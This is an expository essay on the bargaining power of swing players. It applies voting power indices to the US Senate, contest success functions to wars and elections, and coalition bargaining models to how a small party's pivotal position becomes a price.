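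Jeffords was in the same position as the small party in an even race, with a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3, or 2/3 if the parties refuse to work together directly. He would have decided everything only if the parties had opposed each other on every vote and a simple majority had always been enough. In 2001 the Senate needed 60 votes to end debate on most bills. One party's 50 votes plus his made only 51, so he was a dummy on any bill that one party voted as a bloc to delay. He was decisive on matters that a simple majority could settle, such as which party controlled the chamber, where he sided with the Democrats.

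His position also depended on his willingness to leave. Before he left, any other Republican senator could have ended the party's control by leaving, because its majority rested on a single tie-breaking vote. An index that treats each party as one player can't show which member will break away.

Two independent candidates, Dan Osborn in Nebraska and Seth Bodnar in Montana, hoped to occupy the same position after the Senate elections of November 2026. They said they would join neither party's caucus, the group that organises the chamber and votes for its leaders. Republicans went into the elections with a 53–47 majority, and Democrats needed 51 seats because Vice President JD Vance could break a tie (Skinner, Gooding and Frank, *Senate election results*, 2026). In KJZZ's *Independent candidates sense a moment. Some Democrats hope they're right* (2026), Bodnar argued that an independent willing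 to work with either party has real strength in a closely divided Senate.

The arithmetic supports him only if the result is very close. With Vance breaking ties for the Republicans, a single independent is the swing player only when there are 50 Democrats and 49 Republicans, as in 2001. If either party wins one more seat, it has control without help. Two independents voting together are the swing player when there are 50 Democrats and 48 Republicans, or 49 of each.

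The result was far outside this range. Osborn lost to the Republican Pete Ricketts, as CBS News (2026) projected, and the Democrats finished with a majority of 56 to 44. The 56 include two independents who sit with the Democrats, according to Scripps News' *Mary Peltola projected to flip Alaska Senate seat, giving Democrats 56-44 majority*. If Osborn had won, the Senate would have split 56, 43 and 1, and he would have been a dummy on any party-line vote. Even the two independents couldn't gain leverage by forming their own bloc, since the Democrats would still have 54 seats. Six members of the majority would have to switch sides together before the Republicans, with Vance's vote, could win. This margin leaves no room for a swing player, and 2001 is still the better example of a Senate that had one.

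### Before anyone counts the votes

The tables use known seat counts. Before an election, a small party deciding what to promise, or a rival deciding whether to approach it, has only a forecast. The small party's expected voting power then falls gradually as the forecast margin widens, because the actual margin may be narrow enough for its votes to matter.

Suppose a party is sure of its $w$ seats and the forecast for the margin between the two blocs is $m$. The forecast is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ seats, which means that about two thirds of results fall within $s$ of the forecast. The margin can come out in favour of either bloc, and the party is pivotal if it lies between $-w$ and $w$. The chance of this is

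$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w-m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-w-m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below $x$. With 4 swing seats, a forecast error of 10 and an expected margin of 0, this is $\Phi(0.4) - \Phi(-0.4)$, or $0.655 - 0.345 = 0.31$.

| Expected margin | Chance of being pivotal, by the formula | In whole seats: either bloc can win with the party | In whole seats: only the larger bloc can |
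|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 24% | 15% |
| 10 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The formula treats seats as divisible, but two blocs that share 96 whole seats always differ by an even number, so a margin of exactly 4 has a noticeable chance of occurring. At that margin, the party can help only the larger bloc. The last two columns separate this case by spreading the same curve over whole seats. The formula in effect counts half of these results, which is reasonable because the party's index is also half as large there as at smaller margins.

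If the seats were certain, the party would be a dummy at a margin of 10 or 20. With a forecast error of 10 seats, its chance of being pivotal is about three fifths of its maximum at an expected margin of 10, and about a seventh at 20. The index it can expect before the election is this chance multiplied by 1/3, the index it has when it is pivotal. The expected index is about 0.10 in an even race and falls to 0.04, the party's share of the seats, at an expected margin of about 14. The party can therefore expect more than proportional power over a fairly wide range of forecasts, even though only three exact divisions of the seats would make it a swing player.

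Uncertainty helps a small party when the race looks one-sided but hurts it when the race looks even. Doubling the forecast error to 20 seats cuts the party's chance of being pivotal in an even race from 31 to 16 percent, because large margins become more likely. At an expected margin of 20 seats, the same change raises that chance from 5 to 10 percent. A small party in a one-sided race should therefore prefer to make deals early, while the result is still in doubt, whereas the leading rival has reason to wait for better information.

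The calculation is close to one by Penrose, whose results Felsenthal and Machover describe for a bloc that always votes together while everyone else votes at random. If 96 other members each toss a coin, the margin between the yes and no votes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, almost the same as the forecast error of 10. The 31 percent figure for an even race is therefore very nearly Penrose's measure of the power of 4 votes among 100. Penrose admitted that random voting doesn't match the facts as people usually understand them, but argued in a 1952 book that voting is more random than it seems to the voter, because outsiders can't easily predict what representatives will do. The forecast version drops his assumption that the two sides are level on average, the assumption that matters most to a small party facing a clear leader.

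Both calculations also make power roughly proportional to size again. In an even race with a forecast error of 10, a party with 1 seat has an 8 percent chance of being pivotal, a party with 2 has 16 percent and a party with 4 has 31 percent. A lone independent in the Senate would have had about an 8 percent chance even if the forecast, with Vance counted among the Republicans, had been a dead heat. Once the count is final, a single seat has as much power as either bloc if the two are exactly tied. At any other margin, it has no power or helps only one side.

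The weakest part of the calculation is the bell curve. Election forecasts sometimes miss by much more than their stated error, because polls in different places tend to be wrong in the same direction. If very large misses are more common than the curve implies, the 5 percent chance at an expected margin of 20 is probably too low. The calculation also assumes that the party knows its own seats and that no other small party is competing to fill the gap. With a split of 46, 44, 7 and 3, a narrower margin wouldn't have helped the smallest party, since even a tie between the blocs would have left it a dummy.

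## What extra strength is worth when the outcome is uncertain

Wars, election campaigns and lawsuits have no quota. The stronger side usually wins, but not always, so an analyst can't list the winning coalitions that voting indices are based on. Economists instead use a contest success function, a formula that turns the strengths of two sides, such as their troops, advertising money or lawyers' hours, into each side's chance of winning. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya compare these formulas to the production functions that relate a factory's output to its inputs, except that the output here is a probability and each side's effort reduces the other's chance of winning.

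Let $A$ be the strength of the leading rival, $B$ that of the trailing rival, and $p$ the leader's chance of winning. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock used the ratio form to study rent-seeking, the money and effort that interest groups spend on winning favours from a government:

$$p = \frac{A^m}{A^m + B^m}$$

The exponent $m$ sets how decisive an advantage in strength is. In the simple ratio form, where $m$ is 1, a side with 60 percent of the combined strength wins 60 percent of the time. If $m$ is 4, the same side wins about 84 percent of the time.

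The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the difference form, in which only the gap between the two sides matters:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(A-B)}}$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718, and $k$ serves the same purpose as $m$ in the ratio form. If $k$ is 0.1, a lead of 10 units gives a 73 percent chance of winning, whether the two forces are 20 and 10 or 1,010 and 1,000.

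Neither the simple ratio form nor the difference form looks right in every case. In an example from Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, two fighters beat one fighter two thirds of the time. The simple ratio form then gives 2,000 fighters the same two-thirds chance against 1,000, and gives 1,001 fighters almost exactly an even chance against 1,000. The difference form gives the 1,001 fighters a two-thirds chance and makes the 2,000 practically certain to win.

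### The value of one more unit

The marginal value of strength is the rise in a side's chance of winning when it gains one more unit. Differentiating the two formulas gives:

| | One more unit for the leader | One more unit for the trailing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | $m\,p(1-p)/A$ | $m\,p(1-p)/B$ |
| Difference form | $k\,p(1-p)$ | $k\,p(1-p)$ |

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 1/4, when the contest is even, and it shrinks as the result becomes more predictable. In the difference form, the gain from an extra unit of strength varies only with this product, so the unit adds the same amount to either side's chance of winning. In the ratio form, a unit adds more for the side that has less. With forces of 130 and 70 and an exponent of 1, one more unit raises the weaker side's chance by 0.325 percentage points and the stronger side's by 0.175.

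These two figures add up to half a percentage point, as they would for any division of the 200 units. In the simple ratio form, as the leader pulls ahead, extra strength becomes less useful to the leader and more useful to its rival by the same amount. A third party that could help either side therefore loses no leverage when the margin widens.

### Swing value

The swing value is a side's chance of winning if the swing player joins it, minus its chance if the swing player joins the rival. It is the same for both rivals, since whatever one side's chance gains the other's loses. If the swing player has strength $s$ and its strength simply adds to that of its partner, the swing value in the simple ratio form is

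$$\frac{A+s}{A+B+s} - \frac{A}{A+B+s} = \frac{s}{A+B+s}$$

The margin between the two rivals drops out, and a race between research laboratories shows why. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which each firm runs a number of independent trials and the firm with the best result wins. Every trial has the same chance of being the best, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of the trials, which is the simple ratio form. A third firm's trials decide the race only if the best result is among them. The chance of that is the third firm's share of all the trials, however the other trials are divided between the two rivals.

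Now let $d$ be the margin, $A - B$. In the difference form the swing value works out as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(d+s)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(d-s)}} = \frac{e^{ks} - e^{-ks}}{e^{kd} + e^{-kd} + e^{ks} + e^{-ks}}$$

The margin appears only in $e^{kd} + e^{-kd}$, which is smallest, at 2, when the rivals are level and grows as either pulls ahead. The swing value is therefore highest when they are level and falls as either one's lead grows.

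The next table gives swing values for a third party with 10 units when the two rivals have 200 between them.

| Formula | Margin 0 | Margin 20 | Margin 40 | Margin 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Difference, $k$ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Ratio, exponent 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Difference, $k$ = 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
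| Difference, $k$ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.006 |

Whether closeness matters at all depends on the formula. At parity, the third party is worth almost ten times as much in the last row as in the first, and at a margin of 60 it is worth an eighth as much. These differences come mainly from how decisive strength is. The second and fourth rows show that it matters little whether the formula is a ratio form or a difference form. When the total strength stays the same, a ratio form with exponent $m$ behaves much like a difference form with $k$ equal to $2m/(A+B)$. With an exponent below 1, the pattern reverses, and the swing value rises slowly as the margin widens.

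The ratio and difference forms give different results when the size of the contest changes. If both rivals double their forces from 100 to 200, the third party's swing value falls from 0.048 to 0.024 in the simple ratio form and from 0.19 to 0.10 with an exponent of 4. In the difference form it stays at 0.46, because the margin between the rivals is still zero.

A third party could also fight for itself, and Hirshleifer gives versions of both formulas for any number of contestants. Against two rivals with 100 units each, a third party with 10 would win with a chance of 0.048 in the simple ratio form, exactly its swing value. A weak third party has leverage out of proportion to its strength only in decisive contests. With an exponent of 4, the third party's chance of winning alone is about 1 in 20,000, while its swing value is 0.19. In the difference form with $k$ at 0.1, the figures are about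 1 in 16,000 and 0.46.

### From a contest to a vote

The weighted vote is the extreme case of a decisive contest. If the third party stays at 10 units and $k$ rises to 1, the swing value is almost 1 at parity, 0.88 at a margin of 8, 0.5 at a margin of 10, 0.12 at a margin of 12 and almost 0 at 20. As $k$ grows without bound, the swing value approaches 1 when the margin is smaller than the third party's strength and 0 when the margin is larger, which is the rule for when a small party is pivotal. When the margin equals the third party's strength, the swing value approaches 1/2, because the third party's help makes the leader certain to win but only brings the trailing rival level.

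As its exponent grows, the ratio form approaches the same limit. Hirshleifer points out that this limit matches the combat equations Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, in which the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

A less decisive contest amounts to a vote whose margin nobody knows in advance. Suppose each side's performance is its strength plus luck, and the better performance wins. If the luck follows a bell curve, the chance of winning follows the probit form. The third party's swing value is then the chance that luck leaves the two rivals close enough for its help to change the winner. Its formula is the one that gave a party with 4 seats a 31 percent chance of being pivotal before an election, with luck in place of the forecast error.

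The other two formulas follow from different assumptions about luck. The difference form assumes that luck is added to strength and follows an extreme value distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. The ratio form assumes that luck multiplies strength and follows what Jia and colleagues call an inverse exponential distribution.

Uncertainty about the judge can have the same effect as luck. In Stergios Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya's model of a trial, the judge convicts if the probability of guilt, given the evidence, passes a threshold. If both parties know the threshold and the judge's initial opinion, the result is certain once they have produced their evidence, as in a vote with a quota. If they don't know the judge's initial opinion, each side's chance of winning changes smoothly with the evidence. In one version, that chance is the side's share of the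 total evidence, adjusted for any bias.

Skaperdas had derived the formulas from general principles in 1996. He required that the chances be probabilities, that they depend only on the efforts and not on who makes them, and that a side's chance rise with its own effort and fall with its rivals'. He also required that the same rule govern contests among fewer contestants, and that the odds between any two not depend on a third party's effort. These conditions imply that each side's chance is its share of the total contributions, where a side's contribution is some increasing function of its effort. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor leaves the chances unchanged, the formula must take the ratio form. If adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged, it must take the difference form.

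An analyst can choose between the ratio and difference forms by considering two armies of 1,000 and 900. The ratio form fits if the larger army would have the same chance of winning after both grew tenfold, and the difference form fits if it would have the same chance after each gained 5,000 soldiers. In many contests, probably neither form fits. Hwang's formula covers the cases in between, with the ratio and difference forms at its two extremes.

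### What battles suggest

Hirshleifer defended the difference form mainly on military grounds. He argued that commanders gain enormously when their force grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. Each additional unit should therefore add more than the last until the two sides are equal, and less after that. In the difference form, the turning point is at equality. In the ratio form it comes earlier, at 88 percent of the rival's strength when the exponent is 4. With an exponent of 1 or less, each additional unit adds less than the last from the start.

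He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Dupuy's curves put the turning point close to equality, and he attributed the small displacement to the superior effectiveness of German units. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) later proved that the problem is not limited to Tullock's formula, because no smooth formula that depends only on the ratio of forces and treats both sides alike can have its turning point at equality.

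Hirshleifer also objected that, in the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. In real wars, a victor must use resources to find and seize all the spoils, so a country that surrenders may still keep something. He thought the ratio form suited wars on a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness, while the difference form suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

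These arguments favour the difference form for battles, but they matter less to a swing player than to a general. With an exponent of 4, the turning point is in the wrong place by Hirshleifer's standard, but swing values still peak when the two sides are equal. A swing player needs to know how decisive strength is, and the shape of the curve at equality doesn't determine that.

Direct estimates are scarce. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, review research on battle records from 1600 onwards that Dupuy's institute compiled. Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt used these records in 2002 to estimate what decides whether an attacker wins. Raising the ratio of the attacker's force to the defender's by one increased the attacker's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. Leadership added 45 points, morale 27 and intelligence 26. Rotte and Schmidt still concluded that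 troop numbers remained crucial throughout the period. Their 5-point estimate applies to battles in which the attacker had about twice the defender's force, so it is weak evidence about what extra troops add when armies are nearly equal. The larger figures for leadership and intelligence suggest that a small ally could matter far more for its skills than for its size.

The data also make it hard to compare the forms. The Second World War records give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so nobody can fit the difference form to them. Historians rated qualities such as morale after they knew who had won, although Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that the resulting bias is not severe. Commanders also add or withdraw troops in response to how a battle is going, so the outcome and the measured effort affect each other.

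According to Jia and Skaperdas, Hwang found that the ratio form fitted the battles of seventeenth-century Europe. This is evidence against Hirshleifer's preference, but only for that century. It also does not settle a swing player's position, because the ratio form covers both the flat first row of the table and the peaked third row. Jia compared the forms using National Basketball Association results and found that the probit form did best. Other researchers have found the probit and difference forms almost impossible to tell apart with realistic amounts of data.

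The appropriate form may depend on what counts as a single contest. Häfner's *Clausewitz on Auctions* (2012) models each battle as an auction won by the side that makes the greater effort, and a war as a tug-of-war made up of such battles. Häfner offers this structure as a reason to use Tullock's form for the whole war. If he is right, a small ally could be close to decisive in one battle and still have a modest swing value in the war.

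### Why rivals spend most when they are level

So far the two rivals' strengths have been fixed, but rivals also choose how much to spend on strength. The usual claim is that they spend most when they are evenly matched. An underdog gains little from extra effort because it will probably lose anyway, so it cuts back, and the favourite can then cut back too. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

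In the simple ratio form, suppose both rivals value the prize at 100, and each unit the favourite spends creates $t$ times as much strength as a unit the underdog spends. Each rival keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. Both therefore spend $100 \times p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the favourite's chance of winning. Evenly matched rivals spend 25 each. If $t$ is 3, the favourite wins three times in four and each rival spends 18.75. If $t$ is 9, each spends 9.

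The difference form can discourage effort much more than the ratio form. Hirshleifer gives an example in which $k$ is 0.04 and two equally capable rivals value the prize at 400 and 100. The rival with more at stake spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and keeps a 7 percent chance of winning. If both value the prize at 100, neither spends anything, because the first unit of effort adds only $k/4$, or 0.01, to a side's chance, and that gain is worth just what the unit costs. Neither outcome is possible in the ratio form. If nobody spent anything under that form, the smallest investment would raise a side's chance from one half to certainty.

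Peace at parity means that evenly matched rivals don't always spend heavily. For every combination of stakes in the difference form, Ewerhart found a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change. When both stakes are low, neither side spends anything. When one is much higher, the other side submits. In between, the weaker side may switch unpredictably between doing nothing and attacking heavily, which Ewerhart calls insurgency. When both stakes are high and similar, both sides vary their spending at random, which he calls war. A third party negotiating during such a war can't know the margin in advance, so it has to average the swing value over the possible margins.

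*The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) extends the analysis to any number of contestants when luck plays little part. Each contestant then either always stays out or sometimes bids close to the second-highest value that anyone places on the prize. In a numerical example with three identical contestants, one never spends anything, and the other two together have a 17 percent chance of spending more than the prize is worth. When two contestants value the prize at 100 and 90, the one who values it less stays out about a tenth of the time, and at 100 and 50 this rises to about half the time. These results support the discouragement effect in decisive contests. They also suggest that even a capable third party may do better by not fighting for the prize itself, although in the model it can't sell its help to one of the others.

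The effect is less general than economists often assume. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) found that, among the commonly used models in which only the contestants' relative abilities matter, only the one in which evenly matched rivals spend 25 each, along with its mathematical equivalents, fits the standard account exactly. In another model, in which luck is spread evenly over a fixed range, total effort rises as the players become less equal. Researchers have also found mixed effects in sport, where the presence of a superstar lowered other competitors' performance in golf and chess but raised it in sprinting and swimming.

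Basketball offers a simpler example of teams easing off once a result is clear. Before estimating his formulas, Jia removed every game in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often send on their substitutes with a lead that large. They do this partly to protect their best players from injury, so discouragement is not the only reason teams ease off.

When two rivals are evenly matched, heavier spending by both doesn't necessarily make a swing player more valuable. In the ratio form, it lowers the player's swing value because the player's strength becomes a smaller share of the total. In the difference form, spending that leaves the margin between the rivals unchanged doesn't affect the swing value.

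### The most a side should pay

A side that cares only about its average gain should pay no more for support than the swing value multiplied by the prize, which is the difference to that side between winning and losing. Suppose the prize is worth 100 million to each rival and $k$ is 0.1. The most either should pay a third party with 10 units is then 46 million at parity, 22 million at a margin of 20, 4 million at a margin of 40 and about 600,000 at a margin of 60.

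Much of this is payment to avoid harm. At a margin of 20, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if the third party stays neutral, 95 percent with its help, and 73 percent if it helps the rival. The help itself is worth 7 million to the leader, and keeping it from the rival is worth another 15 million. For the trailing rival, the help is worth 15 million and keeping it from the leader is worth 7 million. Each side would therefore pay up to 22 million, so being behind doesn't by itself make a side willing to pay more. If one side values the prize twice as much as the other, however, it would pay up to twice as much, whether it is ahead or behind.

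The full ceiling applies only if the third party would otherwise join the rival. If it would stay neutral, the leader should pay at most 7 million. Bargaining determines how much of the ceiling the third party can obtain.

Either rival may also be able to buy strength elsewhere. In the difference form, a side that loses the third party to its rival must add twice the third party's strength, here 20 units, to have the same chance of winning as it would have had with the third party's help. It needs 10 units to replace the missing help and 10 to match its rival's gain. If strength costs 500,000 a unit, the 20 units cost 10 million, so paying 22 million for the alliance would be a mistake, provided the rival doesn't respond by buying more strength. The third party has the most leverage when it offers something that neither rival can buy elsewhere in time.

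The ceiling also assumes that an ally's strength adds fully to its partner's. Jia and colleagues report experiments by T. K. Ahn and others in which people spent less when they competed in a group than when they competed alone, apparently because some left the effort to others. If a swing player with 10 units would contribute only 5 after joining, its swing value when the two sides are equally strong and $k$ is 0.1 falls from 0.46 to 0.24, and a side should lower its offer accordingly.

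## How bargaining turns a deciding position into a price

The swing value limits what a rival should pay for a third party's help, but neither it nor a power index determines how much of that sum the third party gets. In the assembly of 99, where blocs A and B have 49 and 48 votes and the small party C has 2, C's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3. Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that such an index describes what a player can expect before any coalition forms, whereas a price is what the player receives in the coalition that does form. Very different prices can therefore average out to the same expected payoff.

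Suppose the prize is 1 and each of the three pairs forms equally often, so C is on the winning side two times in three. If partners split the prize evenly, C gets 1/2 each time it wins and 1/3 on average. Now suppose that whichever party starts the talks keeps 2/3 and gives its partner 1/3. C then gets 2/3 in a third of cases, 1/3 in another third and nothing in the rest, which again averages 1/3. The index is consistent with both ways of splitting the prize, so a party deciding what to ask for needs a theory of how the parties bargain.

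Power indices also ignore what a coalition costs to assemble, because they treat every order of joining, or every combination of members, as equally likely. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, object that anyone assembling a majority will look for the cheapest one, so cheap coalitions should form much more often than expensive ones.

### Why no division is safe

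The core is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by breaking away and sharing what it can win alone. In the assembly of 99, any two parties can win the whole prize. Suppose A and C agree to take half each. B has nothing, so it can offer C 0.6 and keep 0.4. A now has nothing, so it can offer B 0.5 and keep 0.5. That leaves C with nothing, and it can offer B more than A did.

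A division is in the core only if each pair of parties (A and B, A and C, B and C) gets at least 1 between them. Adding the three conditions counts each party twice, so the three shares must total at least 3/2. The prize is only 1, so the core is empty. Montero (2017), in *Proportional Payoffs in Legislative Bargaining with Weighted Voting*, notes that the core is empty in every weighted majority vote unless some player has a veto, meaning that the player belongs to every winning coalition.

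If A and B will never join each other, C has a veto and the condition on A and B disappears. The other two conditions leave nothing for either bloc, so C gets the entire prize, as it does under the nucleolus. C's Shapley–Shubik index is only 2/3, because in the two orders where C joins first, A or B counts as pivotal by joining next. That bloc has little to bargain with, because C can turn to its rival.

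If two blocs hold 50 and 46 seats in a house of 100 and a small party holds 4, the larger bloc has a veto. The core then gives it everything and the small party nothing, although the small party's index is 1/6. If the blocs refuse to join each other, the larger bloc and the small party both have vetoes. Every division between those two is then in the core, so the core does not determine the small party's share.

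When the core is empty, the result depends on the procedure: who makes the offers, whether others can amend them and how much the players lose from delay. Talks can still end, since parliaments without a veto player do form governments.

### Who makes the offers

In 1989, David Baron and John Ferejohn published the most widely used model of this kind. A random draw selects one party to propose a division of the prize, and all the parties vote on it. If a majority accepts, the game ends. If not, another draw selects a proposer, and the process repeats.

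In the assembly of 99, suppose the parties lose nothing by waiting and each is equally likely to propose. The three parties are interchangeable, so each expects 1/3 from starting a new round and will vote for any proposal that gives it at least that much. The proposer needs only one partner, so it offers 1/3 to one of the others, keeps 2/3 and leaves the third party with nothing. The proposal passes in the first round because the partner might get nothing in the next round if it refused. Size doesn't affect the split, so if C is the proposer, it keeps 2/3 and gives 1/3 to a party with 49 votes.

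This solution assumes that parties act the same way in every round, whatever has happened before. Baron and Ferejohn found a great many other equilibria without that assumption, and defended it for its simplicity. The assumption rules out, for example, a party punishing another for an earlier insulting offer, which real politicians may well do.

The proposer's share also depends on the rule for amendments. Under a closed rule, the parties vote on the proposal as it stands. Under an open rule, another party can first try to amend it, so the proposer has to offer larger shares, sometimes to more partners, to discourage amendments. *Models of Elections* (Squintani) summarises the usual conclusion that the proposer's advantage is smaller under an open rule. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) has since reworked the open-rule model and found longer delays and less equal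 divisions than Baron and Ferejohn predicted, so an open rule probably protects weaker partners less than people thought.

Demand bargaining gives a more equal result. In the version that Massimo Morelli published in 1999, parties take turns naming the share they want for joining, and a coalition forms once the demands of a majority add up to no more than the prize. Suppose A goes first and asks for 0.6. B does better by asking for 0.59 than by settling for the remaining 0.4, because C can then get 0.41 by joining B and only 0.40 by joining A. C joins B, and A gets nothing. A can avoid this only by asking for no more than 1/2. If A asks for 1/2, B does the same, and the two form a coalition.

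Going first no longer brings a bonus, and the partners divide the prize by voting weight. This is one version of Gamson's rule. The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that coalition partners divide the gains in proportion to the votes each brings. A swing player's share depends heavily on whether those votes are measured in seats or in voting weights, the smallest whole numbers that leave the same coalitions winning. If A and C divide the prize by seats, C gets 2/51, or about 0.04. If they divide it by voting weight, each has a weight of 1 and C gets 1/2.

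| How the parties settle | C's share if it starts the talks | C's share if a bloc approaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Baron–Ferejohn, closed rule | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Demand bargaining | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gamson's rule, by seats | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Core, if A and B never join each other | 1 | 1 |

Under these theories, the same two votes can therefore earn anywhere from a twenty-fifth of the prize to all of it. The argument for dividing the prize by voting weight is that seats beyond what a coalition needs don't make a party harder to replace. Seat counts, however, are visible to everyone and hard to dispute. Bargaining theory favours voting weight, but cabinet records are needed to show which measure politicians use.

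### A price per vote

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere argue from elementary economics that perfect substitutes should have the same price. Suppose a party with one vote expects 2 units of money from the bargaining and a party with two votes expects 5. Anyone building a majority can get two votes from two one-vote parties for 4 units, so nobody will approach the two-vote party. Its expected payoff then falls until it costs no more than the pair. In equilibrium, a party's expected share is proportional to its voting weight.

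This fits the assembly of 99 because the votes in the argument are voting weights, not seats. All three parties have a weight of 1, so they have the same price. Demand bargaining also leads to a uniform price per unit of weight, but a higher one. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculate that, in a large parliament, a partner gets about its share of the total weight in the Baron–Ferejohn model and nearly twice that in demand bargaining. In demand bargaining, the members of the winning coalition have little more than half the weight and divide the whole prize in proportion to their weights, whereas in the Baron–Ferejohn model the proposer keeps what is left after its partners get their shares.

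Snyder and colleagues found an exception when every party is equally likely to propose. A small party can then get more than its weight would justify, because its chance of proposing can be worth more than its votes. Luxembourg had no voting power in the Council of Ministers of 1958, but the model gives it an expected payoff of 1/21, or about 0.048, because it has a one-in-six chance of proposing and would keep 2/7 of the prize after giving other members enough to win their support. When the Community enlarged in 1973, Luxembourg gained a little voting power, but its expected payoff in the model fell to 0.035 because more members shared the prize.

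Equal chances of proposing are hard to believe when one party has 20 times the seats of another. Snyder and colleagues showed that payoffs can be proportional to weight again if the chance of proposing is too. Montero found that this condition is often not enough in the small legislatures that actually exist.

If every vote has the same price, the cheapest winning coalitions are those with the least total weight. Her condition is that probabilities can be assigned to these coalitions so that every party is equally likely to be in the one that forms. Otherwise, some parties are in excess demand and others in excess supply. The assembly of 99 meets the condition, because each party is in two of the three pairs.

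In a house with 38, 25, 25 and 12 seats and a quota of 51, the parties cannot all have an equal chance of being in the winning coalition. The largest party can win with either middle party, and the two middle parties can win together only if the smallest joins them. The same coalitions win if the parties have weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and need 5. Because the smallest party is useful only alongside both middle parties, equal chances would require those three to form every winning coalition, which would always exclude the largest party. Montero calculates expected shares of 5/14, 4/14, 4/14 and 1/14. The middle parties get more than their weights imply because both sides want them, while the smallest gets 0.07 instead of 0.125.

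Montero then checked 378 governments from 14 countries, using the voting weights that Snyder and colleagues had calculated for the parties. The condition held in 69 percent of cases, or 59 percent without the simple cases in which all weights are 0 or 1. It held in every case in Australia and Austria but in only 28 percent in Italy. Where it failed, most parties' expected shares were still close to their weights, but the smallest parties in several of these games could expect less than half of their weight. A small party that isn't the only possible partner should therefore be cautious about using its voting weight to estimate its share.

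### Offers from elsewhere

When the seats are 50, 46 and 4 and the two blocs refuse to join each other, the larger bloc and the small party need each other, so their talks are ordinary two-sided bargaining. Suppose they can win a prize of 1 together, and the smaller bloc offers the small party 0.4 to stay out of any government. That 0.4 is the small party's outside option, which is what it gets if it deals with someone else instead.

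The traditional approach splits the difference. The small party is sure of 0.4, so the deal creates 0.6 of new value. Each side gets half of that, so the small party ends up with 0.7. In general, an outside offer of $o$ gives it $o + (1-o)/2$.

The alternative is the outside option principle. If two equally patient bargainers take turns making offers and lose a little from each delay, they settle on 1/2 each. A small party with an outside offer of 0.4 can threaten to leave, but the larger bloc has no reason to believe the threat, because the small party would lose 0.1 by leaving. An outside offer $o$ has no effect until it exceeds 1/2. Above that, the larger bloc only has to match it, so the small party gets the larger of 1/2 and $o$.

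| Outside offer | Small party's share, splitting the difference | Small party's share, outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions against each other in the laboratory in *An outside option experiment*. They argued that economists had often naively treated outside options as what bargainers receive while they disagree. The outside option principle did well compared with splitting the difference. A swing player that collects offers below half the prize may therefore gain nothing from them.

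The principle has limits. Dalmazzo (1992) showed that bargainers go back to splitting the difference if they don't discount the future but the prize shrinks while they talk and the outside offer keeps its value. Each round of delay destroys part of the prize, and the two sides in effect divide those parts between them until only the value of the outside offer is left. This may be the better description when a contest has a deadline and the third party has other work waiting. Bargainers also don't always use the strength they have. In an experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), about a quarter of the time one side was sure of more than half the total even without a deal. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining positions than the theory predicts.

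When either rival could win with the third party's help, the best outside offer usually comes from the other rival, and it is limited by what that rival would pay to win. If each would pay up to 22 million, competing bids should push the price close to 22 million. If one values the prize half as much and would pay only 11 million, the third party can count on about 11 million from the other, and anything above that depends on bargaining.

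### What lowers the price

A pivotal player has less leverage if the rivals can settle with each other. In the assembly of 99, C gets the whole prize in the core if the blocs never join each other. If they can, C gets only 1/3 as a partner in the Baron–Ferejohn model, and nothing when the blocs join each other. Settling is most attractive when the rivals are evenly matched. In the simple ratio form, two level rivals competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each, so a truce would save them 50 in total. If one is nine times as effective as the other, it would save them only 18. Closeness makes a swing player more valuable in decisive contests, but it can also give the rivals more reason to settle without one.

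A second swing party lowers the price too. Suppose D, another party with 2 votes, enters the assembly, so that the votes are 49, 48, 2 and 2 and the quota is 51. A can now win with any one of the others, while B needs either A or both small parties. The voting weights are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and Montero's condition holds. If parties propose in proportion to their weights and delay does not shrink the prize, C's price falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

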